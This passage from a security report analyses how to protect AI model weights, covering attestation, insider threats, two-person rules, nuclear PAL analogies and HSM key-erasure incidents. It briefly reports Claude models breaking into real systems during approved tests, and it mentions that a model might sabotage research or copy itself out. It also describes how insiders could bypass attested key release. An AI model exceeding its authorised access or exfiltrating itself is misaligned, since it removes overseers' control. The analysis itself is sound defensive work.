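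If a signature method is broken, forged signatures work only while somebody still accepts that method, so a key service that switches in time is safe from them. Switching encryption methods may come too late, because a thief who copied the encrypted weights may also have recorded the exchange in which a server received the key to them. If the method protecting that exchange is later broken, the thief can read the weights.

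Some hardware makers had started adopting post-quantum signatures before the announcement. IBM's z16 mainframe, released in 2022, checks its start-up firmware with both a conventional and a post-quantum signature, so an attacker would have to forge both. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, added the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA in its second version. Chip makers can build Caliptra into new processors and accelerators.

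Existing machines are harder to change. Manufacturers can update the software that signs attestation reports on some of them, but the first check at start-up and the method it uses are often in permanent code. A laboratory that buys accelerators today and keeps them for five years will depend on the older signatures for all five, unless the manufacturer built in a second method.

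## Whether attestation can stop an insider or an unauthorized launch

A person with the right permissions could take the weights, or run the model for a purpose its owner would not approve, even if nobody could forge a signature, break an enclave or find a flaw in an HSM.

### What an attestation report leaves out

An attestation report identifies a machine and the software loaded on it, but not who wanted the run or why. If an engineer starts the approved program on an approved server in the morning to answer customers' questions, and starts it again in the evening to help a friend plan a cyberattack, the two reports could be identical apart from the random number that shows each report is new. The key service would therefore have no basis for releasing the key in the morning but refusing it in the evening.

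Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that with a key service, decrypting weights requires authorization under the service's policy instead of "knowing the key". This is an improvement because a company can withdraw someone's permission but can't make them forget a key. However, the safety of the weights then depends on who can grant permissions.

The attestation report also can't show what a model will do once it is running. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests that Anthropic had approved.

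### An outsider, an employee and a signer

Attested key release was designed to stop an outsider who has copied only the encrypted file, and it does, because his computer can't pass attestation and so never gets the key.

An employee might try to run the model on machines she has rented privately. If she loads her own software, its fingerprint won't match and the key service won't release the key. But if the policy checks only the software and the type of chip, she can get a working model by loading the company's approved program, unmodified, on a genuine chip of the right type. She can't read the weights inside the enclave, but she can ask the model anything, probably without the company's usual monitoring.

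Accepting only chips on a list of the company's own would stop an insider from running the model on outside machines. She might then use the company's machines, where attestation would find nothing unusual. The company also needs rules on who may start a run and who may send questions to the model, along with records that somebody reads.

An insider who can both sign code and change the release policy is the hardest to stop. He could write a version of the program that copies the weights to a disk, sign it, and add its fingerprint to the approved list. Secure boot would then accept the program and the key service would send it the key, even though both were working correctly.

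Someone who can edit the policy may not need to write any code to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about enclaves that run in debug mode, which lets an operator watch what happens inside. A policy that releases keys to such an enclave probably exposes the weights to the operator.

In its May 2025 report on the protections it calls ASL-3, Anthropic says they do not cover "sophisticated" insiders. The definition is based on access, and includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An engineer with no unusual skills could qualify, and so could the signer if his job involves those systems.

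This exclusion used to be narrower. Until a revision on May 14, 2025, Anthropic's safety policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," according to the company's record of changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, but the company's August 2026 risk report still left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

### How models have leaked so far

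The two best-known leaks of model weights reportedly came through people who had been given access. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe them in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In 2023, Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter Mistral model leaked. Reports suggested that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies, and that an employee at one of them leaked it.

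Attested hardware would probably have prevented the Mistral leak. Mistral's partners were developing applications, which usually requires a model's answers but not its weights. An employee at a partner company who could only send questions to an enclave would have had no file to post. The leak is good evidence for attested release because the leaker was apparently an ordinary employee without the equipment to attack chips.

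LLaMA is a harder case because researchers often want to examine or modify the weights directly. Volkov and colleagues see the same difficulty with outside safety audits, which they think are too shallow if auditors can only ask questions. They suggest guarded reading rooms where auditors hand over their phones, or locked-down laptops with a screen and keyboard but no way to attach a storage device. A dishonest auditor could still copy what appears on the screen, but copying 70 billion numbers that way would take a very long time.

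Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights in 2025 or 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none happened. An intelligence service with a stolen model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

The known unauthorized use went through ordinary access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the Mythos Preview case in April 2026. One member of a private Discord group worked for an Anthropic contractor or was one. The group used that member's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and kept using it, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

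The group provided screenshots and a live demonstration with its account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. If the account is right, the servers could have passed every attestation check while the group was using them.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but thousands of people in those companies probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, which doesn't follow from what the Discord group did.

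Some misuse doesn't even require entering through the wrong account. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. During distillation, the weights stay on the developer's servers, which operate as intended.

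### Requiring a second person

The most common answer to the insider problem is to require several people's approval. In a post on frontier model security, Anthropic describes a system in which nobody has permanent access to the most important machines. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic says large technology companies use this pattern widely and small laboratories can adopt it too. It later listed two-party authorization for access to weights among the more than 100 controls in its ASL-3 protections.

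The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter. It extends its two-person approval rule to the keys that protect the weights, and one of the two approvers must be a custodian, a member of the most heavily vetted group. In the rooms that hold the protected systems, everyone below custodian level, including vendors, needs an escort.

Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, gives a rough idea of how much such rules help. Suppose that ten of the 50 are custodians, that they are no more honest than the rest, and that dishonest employees always find one another.

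| Who can release the weights | Chance that enough dishonest people exist |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 50 employees | 64% |
| Any two of the 50 employees | 26% |
| Any one of the ten custodians | 18% |
| Two employees, at least one of them a custodian | 11% |
| Two of the ten custodians | 1.6% |

On these numbers, letting any of ten custodians act alone is safer than requiring two signatures from a group of 50. A laboratory that adds a second signature but keeps approving more people may lose most of the benefit. Combining a small group with two signatures is far safer than either measure alone.

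The calculation ignores the chance that a dishonest employee looking for a partner might approach someone who reports it, which makes it too pessimistic. But it also assumes that honest approvers read what they approve, and a tired colleague who accepts every request adds very little security. It also leaves out the case of a thief who has taken over two accounts and doesn't need any dishonest employees.

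How the company enforces the rule also matters. Thiergart and colleagues allow either approval software or a cryptographic method that splits the secret between people. Whoever administers the approval software may be able to switch the rule off. If two people each hold a necessary part of a key, an administrator can't supply a missing part by changing a setting. But changes to the release policy must also require both keyholders. Otherwise, one person who can edit the policy can approve a malicious program without them.

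The rule also depends on who the approvers are. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels by access. It would have everyone complete a background disclosure modeled on the form US officials fill in for a security clearance, and would interview candidates for the top two levels and their references. Custodians would repeat the screening every 13 months, and would face intensive monitoring at work and restrictions after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that privacy laws in states such as Illinois and California, where the industry is centered, permit all the monitoring they want.

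The draft also counts AI models among possible insiders, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to an outside system. Many of the defenses against spies should also help against such models, but this version has no measures specific to them.

### Separate powers, public records and expiry dates

A company can also divide the signer's powers between two teams. One approves and signs the program, and the other controls the key service and decides which fingerprints it accepts. The second team could then withhold the key from a dishonest programmer's program even if it was signed. The Weight Custody Manifest uses a similar division, with signatures from both the model's builder and the key's custodian.

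The division fails if one person has the power to change everything on both teams, as a cloud administrator who can reset both teams' passwords would. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever hosts the key service can also get around a policy enforced only by software. A company that moves its key service to a cloud provider to keep it away from its own programmers therefore gives the provider's staff some of the same power.

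Another proposal is to publish a log of approved software. The log would list each program's fingerprint in order, with cryptographic links that reveal any later change, and the key service would refuse any program that wasn't on it. A dishonest signer would then have to leave a permanent record of a malicious program before using it. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose improperly issued certificates.

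Outsiders can't tell what a program does from its fingerprint alone, so they would also need the source code and a reproducible build. Where that isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using specialized tools to compare the finished program with the source, or relying on an independent group to vouch for the program.

A log is also more useful for detecting theft than for preventing it. If the key service accepts a new entry immediately, the thief may have taken the weights before anyone checks the log. A waiting period of a day or two would give colleagues time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. A laboratory that doesn't want to publish its software could give the log to a second internal team, though outsiders would then have to trust that team.

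The SL5 draft requires laboratories to keep checking attestation reports while machines run and to record the results in logs that reveal tampering. After a theft, investigators could use these logs to see which programs ran on the machines, but the logs alone would not show whether anyone should have approved those programs.

Expiring authorizations limit how long an attacker can exploit a mistake or a stolen account. Suppose an engineer needs access to the weights for four hours a month. If her permission expires after each session, a thief who steals her password at a random moment has about a half-percent chance of finding the access open. Otherwise the thief has to request new access, which a coworker might question.

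Expiry does much less against the engineer herself, because she can choose when to copy the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes, so four hours is enough unless something else limits outgoing data. Expiry also can't affect a copy that is already outside the system.

A single authorization could combine these measures by naming the model, the program, the machines and an end date, and carrying two people's signatures. Hardware and software can check those details. The authorization could also state a purpose, but only people or monitoring software can check whether the questions sent to the model fit it.

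### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons posed a similar problem decades earlier, because the people who held a weapon could use it without permission. By the early 1960s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries, including West Germany and Turkey. US officials worried that a host country's forces might seize the weapons, or that Soviet troops might overrun the bases. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, or PALs, for all US nuclear weapons in Europe. A PAL prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

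Officials also worried about their own commanders. Horace Wade, a general at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and long-range missiles, later recalled worrying that his superior could launch the force under certain conditions.

A permissive action link (PAL) supplies part of what attestation lacks, because the code comes from a higher authority and possession of the weapon isn't enough to use it. US missile submarines apply the same principle by keeping some launch keys in safes that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. A laboratory could likewise reserve the power to authorize a model's use for people who can't log in to the servers.

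When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but couldn't operate the weapons, because Russia controlled their locks (PALs) and the command system. Ukraine agreed to give them up in 1994. This is encouraging for a developer whose servers are in somebody else's building, although a determined government with more time might have found a way around the locks.

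Military planners want a nuclear weapon to work every time its use is properly ordered and at no other time. These aims conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorized user can also stop an authorized one who doesn't have the code. The US military resisted permissive action links (PALs) for a long time, partly because it feared that a malfunction would disable warheads in a crisis. The Navy was the last service to receive them and didn't finish installing them until 1996 or 1997.

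The nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair said that Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried about missing codes. He said crews confirmed this setting as part of their launch checklists until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the locks offered almost no protection against the crews for years.

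An AI company would face the same temptation every day. If it started 500 servers a day and two people each spent two minutes on every approval, the approvals would take more than 33 hours of staff time daily, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests. The company could instead approve a particular program on a list of machines for a week. This is manageable, but the approval would cover every question anyone sent to those machines that week, whereas a nuclear launch order covers one decision.

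The comparison fails most seriously because weights can be copied. A thief who steals a locked warhead has only one warhead, with its lock buried deep inside. Weights must be readable inside the machine that runs them, and a copy taken from there has no lock. Guards can also discover that a warhead is missing and try to recover it before somebody defeats the PAL, but after a thief copies a model, the original is still on the company's servers, working normally.

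## What happened where such mechanisms were in force

The US military feared that a faulty lock would disable a good warhead, and hardware security modules (HSMs) carry a very similar risk. HSMs have been able to erase their keys automatically since at least the late 1990s, so they provide some evidence about what triggers an erasure and what the owner then loses. Frontier AI provides much weaker evidence. Anthropic kept the weights when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, so that episode shows little about erasure. A lack of public reports wouldn't show that no model has been erased by mistake, since a company whose own alarm had wiped a model would have good reason not to mention it.

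### The German health card's root key

Germany's electronic health card relies on certificates, signed statements that a card is genuine. They all depend on one root key, which the operators need to issue new certificates. In 2009 the project was still at the sample-card stage, and its root key was in a hardware security module (HSM) that the company D-TRUST ran for gematik, the organization in charge of the card.

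In early July, D-TRUST had to create a new root. Secorvo (2009), a German security consultancy, explained in its monthly newsletter that the hardware security module (HSM) had registered a power supply problem as an attack and erased all its keys. There was no backup, and several hundred sample cards needed replacing.

On July 15 gematik announced the event and declared in the headline that the security mechanisms for root certificates were effective. The HSM had destroyed the only copy of the key, although there was no attack. The headline was right in the narrow sense that the HSM did what it was designed to do when it detects an attack.

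The key loss is well supported, though the evidence for its cause is slightly weaker. Gutmann (2009) summarized a German news report in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, posted to a cryptography mailing list on July 13. He wrote only that the HSM had failed, leaving the operators unable to sign new certificates or revoke old ones. Secorvo's explanation about the power supply came after gematik's announcement. The two accounts are consistent, but both appear to be second-hand.

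The operators played down the damage. Kelm (2009), replying to Gutmann, noted that they kept pointing out that only "a few hundred test cards" in a test environment were affected, but he still thought it was stupid. Secorvo argued that D-TRUST could have kept the root key in ordinary software for tests with fictional data, or copied the planned live system in full, including the backup and a rehearsal of restoring it. Instead, the test system could erase its keys as the live one would, but nobody could restore them.

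Secorvo also recalled a worldwide banking system that had lost its root keys in the same way almost ten years earlier, shortly after it began operating. Secorvo did not name the system or give details, so this is weak evidence of a second case. Gutmann believed the German loss was the first outside a private system, and said private systems lose root keys much more often.

The German outcome is less reassuring for a company that encrypts model weights than it was for gematik. The lost key was a signing key, so D-TRUST could create another, though this required a new set of cards. If a company loses the key that decrypts its weights, a new key can't open the file encrypted under the old one.

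### A root key on five compact discs

The day after Gutmann's message, Schiller (2009), who managed the network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how he and his colleagues had avoided this problem. They held the root key for a certificate system shared by US universities. They generated the key outside an HSM and then loaded it into two HSMs. They also split the key into five pieces, any three of which could rebuild it, and gave each piece to a different person on a compact disc. A piece is tiny, so each disc held thousands of copies, along with the source code of the program needed to put the pieces together.

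Schiller had learned from an earlier device that if a hardware security module (HSM) holds the only copy of a key, the HSM's maker effectively owns the key. A company that relies on one supplier's HSM to protect its weights could face the same problem if the supplier raised its prices or went out of business.

This plan also has drawbacks. For a while the whole key existed on an ordinary computer, where an insider or a malicious program could have copied it. Schiller and his colleagues were also supposed to check every few years that the discs were still readable, and he said it was "probably time to do that now".

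If each disc independently has a 10 percent chance of being unreadable, the chance that fewer than three of the five work is just under 1 percent. If the discs are neglected and age until each has a 30 percent chance of failing, the chance of having too few rises to about 16 percent. Discs from the same packet may well fail together, which would make the true risk higher.

Secorvo saw the German loss as part of a wider conflict between confidentiality and availability. It gave an example of the opposite mistake to gematik's, a data center "black box" that transmitted its stored data over a wireless network in an emergency. Secorvo suspected that designers often forget that a measure taken for one goal changes what they have to protect for the other. In its view, the two goals can coexist if designers plan for both from the start.

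### What makes an HSM erase its keys

HSM makers publish rules for when their devices erase keys, and these differ more than the common label "tamper-responsive" suggests.

The installation manual for the IBM 4769 card describes the strictest of these mechanisms (IBM, 2021). Each card ships with a device key in battery-powered memory, which it uses to prove that it is genuine and untampered with. If any tamper sensor goes off, "by tampering or accident", or the card loses battery power, it erases this key and never works again. IBM tells owners to protect the key by storing an uninstalled card between 1 and 60 degrees Celsius, so an unheated storeroom in winter could be too cold.

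According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, opening the chassis of a Luna hardware security module (HSM), removing a card, or exposing the device to extreme temperature or voltage normally halts it without erasing the stored keys. The security officer, its most senior administrator, must clear the alarm before the device can return to normal work. The owner can have the device erase the keys by turning on "Decommission on Tamper", which is off by default. The owner can also turn off both the lockout and the erasure, leaving only a warning, but Thales advises against it.

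Thales lets owners of its Luna devices choose between destruction and a reversible lockout, the two options that supporters of each side argue over. It made the lockout the default, even though its customers care a great deal about secrecy. This is modest evidence for the lockout side, although a supplier also has a commercial reason to avoid wiping its customers' keys by mistake.

| Device | Trigger | Response | How the owner recovers |
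|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | Any tamper sensor, or loss of battery power | Erases the device key and stops working for good | Replaces the card |
| Thales Luna | Opened chassis, removed card, extreme temperature or voltage | Halts; erases keys only if the owner chose that setting | Clears the alarm and restarts; needs a backup if the keys are gone |
| Thales Luna | Battery removed or flat | Erases keys | Restores from backup |
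| Thales Luna | Three failed logins as the HSM's security officer | Erases keys | Sets the device up again and restores from backup |
| Entrust nShield | Tampering with the outer case | Returns to factory settings | Combines stored data with several administrators' cards |

By default, opening a Luna device's chassis locks it, but entering the security officer's password incorrectly three times erases it. According to Thales' *Failed Logins*, an auditor who fails ten times is locked out for only ten minutes. The security officer's account is treated differently partly because nobody ranks above the security officer, so there may be no one with the authority to undo a lockout. A timed lockout would avoid this problem, but it would let an attacker keep guessing slowly.

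Batteries are a less obvious danger. Once the battery of a switched-off HSM is flat, its sensors stop working and its owner can't be sure that nobody has opened it, so erasing the keys is a reasonable response. But a company that puts a spare Luna in a safe and forgets about it may find years later that its backup has erased itself, a problem that Schiller's discs don't have.

### Heat, fans and unexplained alarms

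Most of the physical triggers on these lists can occur without an intruder, and heat is the clearest example. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* describes a staged response to the temperature inside the card. At 75 degrees Celsius the card issues a warning. Above 80 it stops until it cools down. Above 88 it registers a more serious tamper event and wipes its temporary memory. If the owner has switched on "Decommission on Tamper", it then also erases the key that unlocks everything else. The card has similar limits for cold, the most serious at minus 40.

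Stages like these give staff a chance to fix a broken air conditioner before they lose anything. They would be harder to arrange for an AI accelerator. The IBM card draws at most about 23 watts, roughly a fiftieth of an NVIDIA B200's maximum. After a cooling failure, an enclosure full of B200s would probably go from the first warning to the last threshold much faster, as would neighboring enclosures that shared its cooling.

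Staff also need to know what caused an alarm before they can decide whether to restore the device. The Luna's list of alarms includes a serious tamper event of "indeterminate cause", and another for the failure of the clock in the tamper circuit. Because a tamper event resets the hardware, the device can't report the cause until somebody reboots it. If heat or cold triggered the event while the device was switched off, the temperature may be back to normal by the time anyone checks.

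A reversible lockout lets a person correct a false alarm, but that person may have little evidence of what caused it, which weakens the case for such lockouts. A technician who has cleared nine unexplained alarms will probably clear the tenth. A developer could reduce the risk of clearing a real alarm by requiring a camera recording or a physical inspection before anyone restores a machine that holds weights.

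Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a way to prevent some false alarms. The fans and power supplies of its nShield HSM, which wear out, are outside the protected boundary, so a technician can replace them without setting off an alarm. Vibration doesn't trigger one either. However, the fan tray also holds the backup batteries for the tamper sensors. If the mains power is disconnected, the technician has one hour to fit a new tray before the device registers tampering. There is no time limit if the device is put on standby instead.

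An enclosure for accelerators could use the idea for its fans and pumps, but not for the accelerators themselves, which also break and which hold the decrypted weights. Replacing one would require opening the boundary, unless the enclosure had spares sealed inside, as Petrie and Aarne suggest.

After a real or false alarm, the nShield returns to its factory state. The owner can then recover the keys by combining encrypted data kept on another computer with cards held by a minimum number of administrators. This resembles Schiller's arrangement, except that it comes with the product. Entrust tells owners who find signs of tampering not to put the device back into operation, even though its keys are recoverable.

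### Recovery from a second device

Microsoft rents out Luna HSMs through Azure, and Microsoft's instructions describe erasure as an ordinary part of maintenance. Each device has two power supplies, so a technician can replace a failed one without causing a tamper event. For some other repairs, Microsoft may require someone to erase the HSM first, so that the technician never handles a device containing a customer's keys. The customer then sets up another HSM and pairs it with the remaining one, which copies the keys to the new device.

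The second device helps only if it survives the event that erased the first. A power fault like the one in Germany could affect every HSM on the same circuit, so two devices side by side might lose their keys together. Someone replying on Microsoft's question-and-answer site understood that an alarm would erase only the HSM that detected the tampering, because Microsoft puts paired devices in different data centers. The reply is hedged, and a customer should confirm it before relying on it.

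According to the same reply, the HSMs erase their keys when they detect tampering, but Thales ships Luna devices with that setting off. Microsoft may have changed the default, or the writer may have simplified. A customer who guessed wrong could lose keys they expected to keep, or leave keys in a device they expected to be empty. A company using rented HSMs to protect model weights would need to check the setting, and preferably trigger an alarm on a test device to see what happens.

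### Why the record is lopsided

In the German case the trigger was an accident, and Secorvo implies the same about the banking system. Real attacks may trigger erasure more often than these cases suggest, because neither side has much reason to report them. When an HSM defeats a thief, the thief won't disclose it, and the owner may not know who the thief was or what they wanted and has little to gain from publicizing how close the thief got.

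Accidents go unreported too. An owner who has a backup restores the keys and has no reason to publicize the incident. The German loss became public partly because it affected a national project and hundreds of cards. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent accidents without a backup, and they can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate that a developer would need for the calculation described earlier.

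These cases are better evidence about what happens after an erasure, because that depends more on the system's design than on who or what triggered it. An owner with a working backup faces an interruption and some work, but otherwise has to replace whatever depended on the key, if that is possible.

For model weights, this supports keeping encrypted backups and dividing the master key among several people, as long as the company periodically tests that it can still rebuild the key.

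The IBM card also suggests a loss that a key backup doesn't cover. An accelerator that erased its own attestation key could still do arithmetic, but its identity could no longer be verified, and a strict key service would not send it any weights. Unless the chip maker had provided a way to issue a new key, the owner could no longer use the expensive accelerator for this purpose, even if a faulty power supply had triggered the erasure rather than an intruder.
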